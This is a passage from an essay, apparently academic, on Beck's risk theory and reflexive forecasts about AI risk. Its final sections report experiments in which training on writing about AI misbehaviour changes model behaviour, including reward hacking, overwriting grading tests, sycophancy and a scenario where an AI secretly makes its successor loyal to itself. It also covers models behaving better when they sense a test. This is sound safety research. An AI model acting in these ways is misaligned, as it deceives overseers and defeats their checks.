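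The French philosopher François Ewald goes further than Beck. "Nothing is a risk in itself", he writes in a passage that *Ontology in Modernity Risks* (Jacobsen, 2011) uses as an epigraph. He adds that anything can be a risk, depending on how one analyses the danger, which still assumes that there is a danger to analyse.

Beck never settled on a view like Ewald's or on its opposite. Rasborg criticises his notion of risk for being both constructivist and realist, and finds the same ambiguity in what he says about ignorance and the mass media. In the 2021 book, Rasborg asks whether risks are "social constructions in our heads or objective realities in the world". Beck gave both answers, sometimes in the same chapter. He admitted in a later interview that he had not fully read the existing research on risk when he wrote *Risk Society*, which may partly explain the ambiguity. He realised only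 afterwards how far he had departed from the conventional meaning of risk, which Rasborg gives as the calculated probability of an unwanted event.

Burgess, Wardman and Mythen are more sympathetic to Beck in *Considering Risk*. They write that he regarded new risks such as climate change as real, and was willing to be inconsistent in his emphasis depending on which misunderstanding he was attacking. For example, he stressed value judgements when arguing with officials, and the toxicity of pollution when arguing with people who ignored it.

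Their example of Beck's point is BSE, or "mad cow disease", in Britain in the 1990s. The government repeatedly told the public that beef was safe and tended to dismiss the possibility of the disease affecting humans, which it later turned out to do. Understanding the episode requires considering both the official definition of the risk, which shaped what people were told and how far they trusted it, and the disease itself, which infected people regardless.

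This explains why Beck wavered, but it doesn't reconcile his two emphases. One way to reconcile them is to separate what exists from how people come to know about it, which is how *A framework for understanding risk based on the concepts of ontology and epistemology* (Ylönen and Aven, 2023) sorts positions on risk. A defender of Beck can then be a realist about hazards and a constructivist about knowledge of them. On this view, hazards exist whether or not anyone has noticed them, but the means by which people learn of them can mislead, and what people come to believe affects how much harm the hazards go on to do. Beck's 2006 lecture fits this view well. He says that we don't know what it is we don't know, "but from this dangers arise", and dangers that arise from what nobody knows must exist before anyone recognises them.

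This is the best defence of Beck, and it keeps most of what he cared about, including his objection that experts have perceptions too. Aven supports that objection. He says in the podcast that experts often restrict themselves to probabilities, expected values and historical data, so ordinary people's perceptions can include uncertainties that the experts leave out, and in some cases reflect the risk better. But one perception can reflect a risk better than another only if the risk is distinct from both, so anyone who defends Beck this way has to give up his statement that risk and perception are identical.

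The Japanese sociologist Kawabata tries to avoid that problem. In *リスク認識論における実在主義とは何か* (roughly, "What Is Realism in the Epistemology of Risk?"), he argues that a risk concerns future damage, which nobody can grasp completely because it doesn't exist yet, so every recognition of a risk is to some degree a construction. He concludes that reality is no longer the opposite of construction, and that there are only different constructions in different places. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a constructed account of a risk can still be wrong about the risk, just as a map can put a river in the wrong place.

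### Four kinds of dependence on knowledge

A risk can depend on knowledge in four ways, and the answer to whether it "exists only once recognised" is different for each.

Beck describes *dependence for detection* when he writes that the newer hazards need the "sensory organs" of science. It is the most common kind of dependence in his book, and it gives the least support to his conclusion, because an instrument can only detect what is already there. A language model that can write working attack software has that ability before any tester prompts it to. Unlike the presence of lead in blood, the ability is a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, and it shows only when someone sends the right prompt. A wine glass is fragile in the same sense before anyone drops it. The claim that a risk "exists only once recognised" is therefore false of hazards like this, although it is true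 of any precautions against them.

*Dependence by classification* has a clearer basis in Beck. He reports that "in some circles" people say that risks nobody can yet manage technically do not exist, at least in scientific calculation or legal judgement. He criticises that attitude, but two pages later he himself writes that both the existence and the urgency of risks fluctuate with people's values and interests.

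*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that scores a person's future risk of various illnesses, and a health insurer that uses the scores to raise premiums. A customer with a bad score then pays more, although their health has not changed. The customer's "high-risk" status is the only part of this example that literally does not exist until it is recognised, because the score creates it.

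Even for a status, whether it can exist before anyone recognises it depends on the rule that creates it. A burglar who is never caught is guilty of burglary but has no conviction, because guilt depends on what the burglar did and a conviction depends on a court. Searle gives the similar example of a banknote that slips through a crack in the floor of the printing works. It is still money, although nobody ever sees it or thinks of it as money, because the general rule covers it. Likewise, GPT-6 Astra could have met OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" model before anyone had rated it, but the pause on some internal work came only with the rating.

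*Causal dependence* could be based on Beck's remark that labour-market forecasts influence what people study. He also complains that the authorities, with the support of science, continually license the "harmless" production of toxic chemicals. If he is right, the official belief that production is harmless leads to more poison in the soil. The AI counterpart is a published jailbreak, which lets people who could never have found the technique themselves misuse a model. In both the chemical and jailbreak examples, the hazard existed first, so it is false that the risk "exists only once recognised". What people knew or believed then changed the size of the danger, which might never have become so large otherwise.

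Occasionally a belief creates the entire danger. A rumour that petrol is running out can send enough drivers to the pumps to empty them, even if there was plenty that morning. This comes closest to Beck's formula but doesn't quite fit it, because the first drivers in the queue hadn't recognised a real shortage. They falsely believed there was one, which helped to cause it.

A risk depends causally on being recognised only if someone or something responds to that recognition. Egner's *Enforced Cosmopolitanization and the Staging of Risks* discusses Beck's idea of a "staging of reality", in which science both identifies and amplifies the risks that people perceive. But a perceived risk can grow while the danger stays the same, and the danger changes only if someone acts differently as a result. Ian Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) distinguishes kinds of thing that react to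 how people classify them, such as patients, who may behave differently after learning their diagnosis, from kinds that do not, such as plutonium. Language models are a borderline case because they are artefacts, like a reactor, but later models may learn from what people write about language models.

*Dependence in measurement* has no real basis in Beck. His hazards are mostly substances, and taking a sample doesn't change the amount of lead in a child's blood. The labour-market forecasts come closest, but people react to the published result, not to the measuring. A familiar example from medicine is that some patients' blood pressure rises in the clinic because they are nervous, which makes them look less healthy than they are. With AI models the worry is usually the reverse, that evaluation awareness makes a model look better than it is.

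In this case, the model recognises that it is being tested. Its tendency to misbehave elsewhere exists whether or not anyone tests for it, and only the good behaviour that the test produces depends on that recognition. Similarly, a high blood pressure reading in a clinic is accurate for the moment it is taken, but a doctor who suspects that nerves raised it will have the patient wear a monitor at home for a day before prescribing anything.

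## Whether a report can be accurate about a risk it changes

Publishing an evaluation report doesn't change the test scores in it, but it can change the future risks it assesses, because companies, regulators and attackers read the report and some act on it. When a risk depends causally on what people know, the report has to forecast an outcome that it also influences, and it isn't obvious that any such forecast could be right.

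A reflexive prediction is one whose publication affects whether it comes true. Sociologists and economists studied such predictions long before anyone tested language models.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the best-known example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A rumour spreads that a sound bank can't pay its depositors. As with the petrol rumour, the people who believe it make it true, here by withdrawing their money, because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash.

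Other predictions become false because people act on them. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

Many statements have effects without being reflexive. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, calls a statement reflexive only if it affects what it describes in a way that bears on whether the statement is true. An economist's warning about a bank can do this, but reclassifying Pluto did not change the planet itself. Ortmann also describes a limiting case, in which saying something is enough to make it true, as with "I resign". OpenAI's announcement that it rates a model "Critical" comes close to that. OpenAI's forecast of what criminals will do with the model is at most reflexive, because it can come true only through what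 other people do.

Reflexive predictions are hard to check. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that events may confirm a false prediction that fulfils itself and refute a correct one that defeats itself. For example, whoever started the rumour about the bank could cite its closure as proof that the rumour was true.

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what businesses did and so change the economy it was about.

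### Why an accurate forecast can still exist

Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern had gone too far. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which some voters switch to the predicted winner and others to the predicted loser. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, wrote about prices. If farmers expect a high price for wheat, they grow more of it and the price falls. A private forecast has no such effect. Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public forecast could still come true.

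Suppose a pollster publishes a figure r for a candidate's share of the vote, and the candidate then gets a share f(r), which depends on r because voters read the poll. Both lie between 0 and 1, so a forecast of 0 is either too low or exactly right, and a forecast of 1 is either too high or exactly right. If the result changes gradually as the published figure rises from 0 to 1, the forecast can't go from too low to too high without being exactly right somewhere on the way.

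That value is a fixed point, where f(r) = r, so the published value is still correct after people have reacted to it. The function f(r) − r is at least 0 when r = 0 and at most 0 when r = 1. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then f(r) − r equals 0 for some r from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. Forecasts of several quantities at once need a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

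The argument depends on continuity, because at a jump the forecast can go straight from too low to too high. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports an objection by the sociologist Richard Henshel that people's reactions aren't continuous, so the theorem rarely applies. The strength of this objection probably depends on how many people are reacting. If a thousand hospitals read a warning and each has its own threshold for reacting, the total reaction will be fairly smooth. A single company with a single threshold will produce a jump, and the big AI developers set thresholds in advance for how they will respond to a dangerous model.

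The theorem also proves only that an accurate figure exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know f. Palacio-Vera stresses how much that involves, including knowing how far people will believe the forecast, since the accurate figure is different for every degree of belief. The same prediction can also have very different effects in different circumstances, as *Performative Power in Science* observes of bank failures. A finance minister's doubts about a bank might cause a run on it, whereas a neighbour's will not.

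Later economists disagreed about how far the result extends. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that, in a general model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases, though only "conceptually", which is little help to a forecaster who has to publish a specific number.

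### Three invented reports

Suppose a developer releases a model that is good at finding security flaws. Its evaluation report gives a chance r that criminals will use the model to shut down a hospital network within a year. Here r means the share of many similar releases after which this would happen, so the figure can be right or wrong. The true chance after publication is f(r), where f depends on how readers react to the figure.

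In **Case 1**, hospitals spend on protection in proportion to the published figure, r. The actual chance is then f(r) = 0.30 − 0.5r for values of r up to 0.60, and zero above that. The testers privately estimate 0.30, which is correct as long as they publish nothing. If they publish it, the hospitals protect themselves and the chance falls to 0.15, half the published figure. The accurate figure to publish is 0.20, the solution of r = 0.30 − 0.5r, because publishing it prompts enough protection to lower the chance from 0.30 to 0.20.

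If the testers don't know f, they could try to reach the figure by publishing each observed value as their next estimate. They publish 0.30 and observe 0.15, publish 0.15 and observe 0.225, then publish 0.225 and observe 0.1875. Each error is half the size of the one before, because each extra point in the report lowers the danger by only half a point. If it lowered the danger by more than a point, the errors would grow. But each round takes a year and a set of similar releases, and models don't stay on the market unchanged for that long. Anthropic released the successor to Fable 5.1 about ten weeks after publishing that model's system card.

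The accurate figure also depends on how far the hospitals believe the report. If they react only half as strongly because they don't quite trust the developer, then f(r) = 0.30 − 0.25r and the accurate figure is 0.24. If the report still gave 0.20, the actual chance would be 0.25.

Palacio-Vera is more hopeful about cases like this. In his model, people adjust their expectations after each forecasting error. Some are "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take. With enough hermits, a public forecast can be correct even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. The hospitals are a little like hermits, because they respond to a high figure by trying to bring it down. But Palacio-Vera's result also relies on people having time to learn.

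**Case 2: the attackers react.** Criminals share their techniques on a forum, and the work is worthwhile only if many of them join in. A published figure (r) of 0.3 or more convinces them that others will. The chance is therefore 0.05 if r is below 0.3, and 0.60 if r is 0.3 or higher. A report of either 0.05 or 0.60 will be accurate. Two testing firms could honestly recommend one figure each, and whichever the developer published would be accurate.

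Both reports are accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one over the other, although the second leads to twelve times as many shutdowns. The developer might even cite those shutdowns as evidence that its testing was good. Continuity guarantees that an accurate figure exists but isn't necessary, since this f has a jump and still has two fixed points. Replacing the jump with a steep continuous curve wouldn't settle which figure to report, because it would add a third accurate one near 0.3.

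The criminals behave like Palacio-Vera's "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one doesn't. A correct private forecast may not exist because there may be no fact, before publication, about what the crowd will do.

**Case 3: the developer reacts.** If the developer's report puts the chance at 0.2 or more, the developer will restrict the model to vetted users. The chance is 0.40 without the restriction and 0.05 with it, so f(r) is 0.40 when r is below 0.2 and 0.05 otherwise. If the report gives 0.40, the developer restricts the model and the chance is 0.05. If the report gives 0.05, the developer doesn't restrict it and the chance is 0.40. No single number is accurate, and revising the report to match the new chance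 each time would only make it alternate between 0.40 and 0.05.

Yet the testers in this case know everything relevant. They can write that the chance is 0.40 if anyone can use the model, and 0.05 if only vetted users can. That statement is correct whether the developer restricts the model after reading the report or ignores the report.

A published figure r leads to some response a(r) by the developer, and a response a leads to some chance of harm h(a), so f(r) = h(a(r)). To publish a single accurate number, the testers have to know both the chance of harm after each response and how the developer will respond to the report. A conditional report works because it only requires them to know the chance of harm after each response. The jump in case 3 is in the developer's rule for choosing a response, which the testers no longer have to predict.

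Conditional statements also help with the other two cases. In case 1, the report can state the chance at several levels of hospital spending. In case 2, it can give the chance with and without a coordinated effort by attackers. Somebody still has to decide whether publishing that sentence is wise, since the attackers can read it too.

Randomising the forecast is another way out of case 3. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can be accurate on average whatever the reaction, even if it jumps. Suppose that, over many releases, the developer randomly publishes 0.200 four times out of seven and 0.199 three times out of seven. The average forecast is about 0.20, and the average chance is (4 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.40) ÷ 7, which is exactly 0.20. But every report is badly wrong about its own model, and the restriction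 falls on models at random. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can pass a demanding set of statistical tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

### Accurate reports and less harmful ones

Case 2 showed that two accurate reports can lead to very different amounts of harm. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general version of this distinction for programs that make predictions about many people at once. Its first example is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default on their loans. The bank charges borrowers it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its program on recent data, the program learns from defaults that its own earlier predictions helped to cause.

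Let L(m, n) be the average loss of program m on the data that arise when program n is in use. Loss here is any measure of how bad a result is, most often the size of the prediction error. In the paper's terms, L(m, n) is the expected value of ℓ(Z; m), where ℓ is the loss on a single case Z, drawn from the distribution D(n) that program n brings about. Two different programs can then claim to be the best:

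- a program s is *stable* if L(s, s) ≤ L(m, s) for every program m;
- a program o is *optimal* if L(o, o) ≤ L(m, m) for every program m.

A stable program is the best one for the data it produces, so the bank sees no reason to change it. An optimal program is the one that does best when each program is judged on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable programs to echo chambers, because the evidence a stable program generates never counts against it.

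Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap with a biased coin. The program receives a feature X, which is +1 or −1, and predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The real chance is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε sets how strongly the prediction shifts the real chance in its own direction. If the loss is the squared error, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable program predicts a chance of 0.625, which is also the real chance. The optimal program predicts about 0.667, when the real chance is only 0.633. Its prediction is slightly wrong, but its average squared error is a little lower (0.2333 against 0.2344) because the prediction makes the coin less random.

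Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second way of doing well *steering*, in contrast to *learning*. In steering, a program changes the world to make it easier to predict, whereas in learning it fits its predictions to the world as it is.

Repeated retraining leads to stability at best. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles on a single stable program if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the program, γ how sharply the loss curves, and β how much its slope can change. They also show that stable and optimal programs lie close together under certain conditions, including that the data respond only weakly. Without those conditions, the gap can be large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods for finding stable points lead to the program with the highest loss.

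The loss can be harm instead of prediction error. Harm is the obvious choice for a report about danger, and the best figure to publish is then the one that makes f(r) as small as possible. In case 1 that figure is 0.60. Publishing it would frighten the hospitals into protecting themselves completely, so no network would go down and the 60% estimate would be far too high. With the accurate figure, 0.20, a shutdown would still follow one release in five.

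This would justify exaggerating only if the same program always produced the same reaction, an assumption that Perdomo and colleagues make explicit. Hospitals that spent heavily for three years because of a reported 60% risk and saw no attacks would stop believing the reports. They would then do less to protect themselves after the next warning, which might be true. So a developer that publishes a report with every release can't treat its credibility as fixed.

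Paying testers for accuracy wouldn't reliably lead them to the better report either. Forecasters are often rewarded by a "proper scoring rule", a formula under which they do best on average by stating what they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examine what happens when the forecast affects the outcome. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, they can design rules under which the highest-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In their simulations of a simple setting, the highest-scoring forecast was often off by more than 5 to 10%.

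Even when every candidate forecast is accurate, the scoring can favour the wrong one. If the two accurate figures in case 2 were 0.40 and 0.98, the average squared error would be 0.24 for the first and just under 0.02 for the second. The second error is smaller because a near-certain disaster is easy to predict, so a tester paid for low squared error would rather publish 0.98.

### Whether changing the outcome counts as success

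The most debated real example is a pandemic model. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published projections of how Covid-19 would spread in Britain under various policies. One graph showed demand for intensive care far exceeding the number of beds, even with the measures then planned. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) describe how the government changed its strategy at once and within days had adopted almost everything the team recommended. Deaths then stayed well below the worst projections, and critics called the model too pessimistic.

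The critics had mostly misread it. The frightening curves showed what would happen if the government did no more than it was planning to, and the government did more. Winsberg, a philosopher of science, insists that anyone judging these models should ask whether they were meant for prediction or for projection. Van Basshuysen and colleagues explain that a prediction is a claim about what will happen, while a projection is a claim about what would happen on certain assumptions. Events can't refute a projection whose assumptions never came true. The misreading may have done harm, since van Basshuysen and colleagues think distrust of the model may have contributed to the government's refusal of a short second lockdown that autumn.

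The Imperial team wanted to change the course of the epidemic, so perhaps it deserves credit for having done so. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, defends this idea using the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin noticed that someone who says "I promise" or "I bet" is doing something rather than describing something, so it makes more sense to ask whether the act succeeded than whether the words are true. He called such utterances performatives, which is where "performative prediction" gets its name. Van Basshuysen argues that scientists sometimes use models in the same way. Economists who design an auction for radio frequencies, or a system that matches organ donors with patients, write down a model and then try to make the real institution behave like it. If people should judge a model by whether it serves its purpose, they should judge a model meant to change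 something by whether it made that change.

Van Basshuysen argues that this differs from prediction, even though a policymaker chooses a policy by asking what each option would lead to. The model's forecast for the chosen policy can come true without the model having made any difference. Suppose modellers recommend paying people to get vaccinated and predict that enough will. The government pays, and enough people get vaccinated, but they would have done so anyway to protect their families. The prediction was right, but using the model did not increase vaccination. This argument seems correct, and it applies to evaluation reports too. If a report warns of an attack and none follows, the warning may have prevented it, or nobody may have been planning one.

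A more serious objection, from Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, is that changing people's behaviour is never a legitimate purpose for a model. They argue that citizens and their representatives need an impartial estimate of costs and benefits, and that scientists who build a model to produce a certain result have already decided for them what the result should be. *Performative Paternalism* describes this as a worry about scientists who pass off their own values as "following the science".

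Van Basshuysen replies that the model has not yet had any effect when the policymaker reads it, so its estimate is still sound when the decision is made. A modeller who exaggerates the danger of a disease to get more people vaccinated does wrong by deceiving, not by wanting more vaccinations. The reply works well for conditional projections, which make up most of his policy examples, but less well for a single figure like those in the three invented cases, because such a figure is accurate only if it already allows for the reaction.

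A model can also steer people without deceiving them. The earlier paper by van Basshuysen and colleagues concedes that modellers may have made economic and psychological damage less prominent by concentrating on intensive care and deaths, and they could have done so while reporting every number honestly. The paper proposes a safeguard, "no wishful modelling", that meets much of the objection. Modellers should ignore a model's effects when they build, choose or release it, though people may consider those effects when judging it afterwards. A testing team following this rule would ask afterwards whether a report had led hospitals to protect themselves, but would never adjust the figure to make them do so.

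The rule is good for the numbers but too strict for the decision to publish. In case 2, a team that ignored the effects of release would publish 0.60 as readily as 0.05.

### What a conditional report has to include

Conditional statements also have mathematical support. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, show that where predictions affect outcomes but not the other facts about a case, a single predictor can serve people with competing aims. Their method learns how outcomes depend on the decision, rather than making a single forecast. Similarly, a hospital that cares only about safety and one that also has to watch its budget could use the same table showing the risk at each level of protection, and choose different levels.

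The Imperial projections of the pandemic were conditional on government policy, but they could still go wrong because people also changed their behaviour on their own, partly because they had seen the projections. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider a rule, in force in Germany for much of the pandemic, that a household could meet only one other person at a time. Somebody could obey it by seeing the same friend every week or a different friend every night, and the virus would spread very differently in the two cases. The choice depended partly on how frightened people were. One of the most influential numbers in the Imperial model represented how well social distancing worked, and publishing the model could change that number.

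If the harm depends on the report directly as well as on the response to it, h(a) in the notation of the three cases becomes h(a, report). Suppose that the evaluation report in case 3 explains how the developer vets its users, and criminals learn from it how to pass. The chance of harm with the restriction might then be 0.12, and publishing the report would have made its statement "0.05 with vetting" false. The fixed-point problem would therefore recur within one of the conditions. Training a later model on the report could also change the harm directly, if models pick up behaviour from what people write about them. Experiments would be needed to test whether they do.

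The testers can deal with this by adding the missing condition, here whether criminals know how the vetting works, or by leaving out the details. They can't list every reaction, so a conditional report is accurate only as far as its conditions cover the reactions that matter. This still requires much less than predicting which reactions will occur.

Nobody can fully check such a report afterwards. If the developer restricts the model, nobody can observe whether an open release would have led to shutdowns 40% of the time. Testing a version of the model without safeguards gives some evidence about what it could have helped an attacker do, but none about how many attackers would have tried.

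## Experiments on training models with writing about AI misbehaviour

If language models pick up behaviour from what people write about them, describing a danger could help to create it. This would be the most literal AI version of Beck's thesis. Researchers test it by training models that differ only in how much writing about AI misbehaviour their training data contains, and comparing what the models do.

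### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Self-fulfilling misalignment is misbehaviour that a model learns from training text about AI systems misbehaving. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, named it in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025).

The proposed mechanism starts with the pretraining data, which includes many stories, essays and forum posts about a powerful AI that people are about to switch off. In many of them, the AI lies or fights back. A model that predicts these texts well has learned what an AI typically does next. The developer later tells the model that it is an AI and has it continue in that role. If post-training never covered a similar situation, the most likely continuation may be the one from the stories. This does not require the model to want to survive.

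The hypothesis covers nonfiction as well as fiction, because an essay arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals also portrays them that way, as does a research paper about a model that lied. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, a news article about the dispute, Turner calls the effect still "pretty hypothetical".

### Documents about reward hacking

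An early test at Anthropic examined reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, without doing what the person wanted. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, used a Claude model to write two large sets of invented documents, one in which Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no examples of it. The researchers further trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to hack.

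One task asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a response counted as a hack if it exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. Before the extra training, the largest model hacked 4.7% of the time on tasks like this. Training on the documents in which Claude hacks raised the rate to 9.1%, while training on those in which it doesn't lowered it to 3.5%. A smaller model showed a similar pattern. Another large model showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

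They also checked whether the model would overwrite the test that grades its code, which is rarer and worse. Training on the documents about hacking raised the rate of attempts from 0.02% to 0.09%, and realistic post-training then brought it back to about zero. Milder effects, such as agreeing with whatever political views the user had mentioned, sometimes survived post-training but were much weaker.

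Post-training may have hidden some of the documents' influence rather than removed it. Hu and colleagues took models that showed almost no sign of reward-seeking after post-training and trained them on toy tasks that rewarded hacking. All the models hacked more afterwards, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about hacking reasoned much more often about how to get the reward.

The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and they used a very large amount of training text. The set about hacking contained 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), all on that subject and about one named model.

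### Models trained from scratch

Hu and colleagues started from models that had already processed a large part of the internet, so they could add writing about AI but not take any away. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained whole models from the beginning and could do both. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text. A shorter stage called midtraining followed, with 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. The four main models differed only in what the data contained about AI:

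- *unfiltered*: ordinary web text, including whatever people had written about AI;
- *filtered*: the same text without nearly all the documents about AI, which made up about 9% of it;
- *misalignment added*: unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave;
- *alignment added*: unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

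The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that a Claude model had written from published work on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. One question comes from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about the near future. In that question, the model is in charge of designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own.

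The synthetic documents retold the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. These held-out questions help to show whether a model has learned something general or only the answers to particular questions. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training. It includes two extra models that received the misalignment text only late in training. The post-training figures are for models given the instruction to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

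| Training data | Matched, before | Held-out, before | Matched, after | Held-out, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misalignment added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misalignment added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Misalignment added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Alignment added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

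Before post-training, the four main models ranked in the order Turner's hypothesis predicts. Filtering cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, extra misalignment text raised them to 51%, and extra alignment text cut them to 9%.

The rise to 51% is weak evidence, because the rate on the held-out questions didn't change. The model seems to have learned how those particular stories end, without acquiring a general tendency to misbehave. The drop to 31% is harder to interpret, because the filter removed every document containing a term such as "OpenAI", "HAL 9000" or "large language models". That removed technical articles as well as stories about AI misbehaviour, and the result doesn't show which kind of writing made the difference.

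The baseline is also a problem, because a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, and 45% is not far from that. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came first. Since the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models could therefore reflect how well each one handled the questions rather than what it was inclined to do.

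The filtered model, which was trained on almost no text about AI, still chose the misaligned action on 31% of the matched questions. Some of those choices were probably guesses, but the experiment does not support the idea that misaligned behaviour exists only because people have described it.

### What post-training did to the effect

All the models then went through the same post-training, on about two million example conversations followed by comparisons between better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model with misalignment text throughout its training was less misaligned than the unfiltered one, at 21% against 34%, and the gap was larger on the held-out questions.

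This is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. That's a reasonable guess, but the model's misalignment also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still getting the same share of misalignment documents, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They could afford only one training run for each condition, so some of these results may be due to chance.

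The two models with late misalignment text behaved as Turner feared. They received about 500 million tokens of it, less than a tenth of what the other model had received, but chose the misaligned action on 67% and 74% of the matched questions, far above guessing. Their rates on the held-out questions rose almost as much. After post-training, both models still chose the misaligned action on at least 42% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. On the held-out questions, both were at 38%, compared with 31%. These results are the study's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, much stronger than the 51% result.

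The result depends on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers told the models only "You are an AI assistant", the held-out rates were 41% and 43%, compared with 39% for the unfiltered model. Differences that small could be noise.

When a model sees writing about AI misbehaviour during training seems to matter more than how much of it the model sees, which is mildly reassuring about evaluation reports. A report on a public website would normally enter the training data as a few pages scattered among trillions of tokens, rather than being concentrated at the end. But developers choose midtraining documents for their quality, and they might well choose a careful technical report.

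### What two-choice questions can show

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option on a questionnaire isn't the same as deceiving anyone, but explain that models of this size can't handle more realistic tests involving tools and long tasks. They also gave their questions to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under ordinary instructions, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. They take this as a sign that the questions are valid. The result does show that the questions are clear, but also that a capable model can distinguish the misaligned answers from the others and give either on request.

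The alignment text has a similar weakness, because it covered much the same subjects as the test. The researchers also tried adding gentler material, including public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kindly AI companion. The novels worked much less well than documents about AIs in the kinds of situation the test questions describe. The drop to 6% on held-out questions suggests that the models learned more than specific answers, but Claude wrote those questions too, in the same style and about many of the same risks.

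The good examples also did not make the model robust to further training on harmful advice. All four main models, including the one with the alignment text, became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them further on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips.

### Tests on larger models

A few weeks after the February 2026 version of the study, OpenAI published *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which tested the same documents on a bigger model. The test used three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models from 2025. One version was trained on 340 million tokens of the misalignment documents, one on the same amount of the alignment documents, and one on neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have masked differences between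 them.

On the two-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences between them were smaller than in the original study. The order did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversation, the versions trained on either kind of document generally behaved as well as the version trained without them, or better. On one of these tests, the version trained on misalignment documents did better than the one trained on alignment documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' scores did not differ significantly on average.

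OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents mainly made alignment more prominent to the model, however the stories ended. If that is right, describing misbehaviour could even help a little. They also mention that the documents may have made the models better at noticing tests without making them better behaved. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also used only one kind of document, at one stage of training, so the finding that this text had little lasting effect on this model may not hold for other texts.

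In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied when models adopt behaviour described in their training documents. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher can pick the cheapest crew, or the crew favoured by a charter of fair rules that never mentions cost. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive lead to the same choice. In cases where the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained instead on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers maximised profit 92% of the time.

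So what people write about AI systems can determine which of two motives a model acquires when its later training is consistent with both. Post-training examples often fit more than one motive. In most of them, an honest model would give the same answers as a model that is honest only when someone might check.

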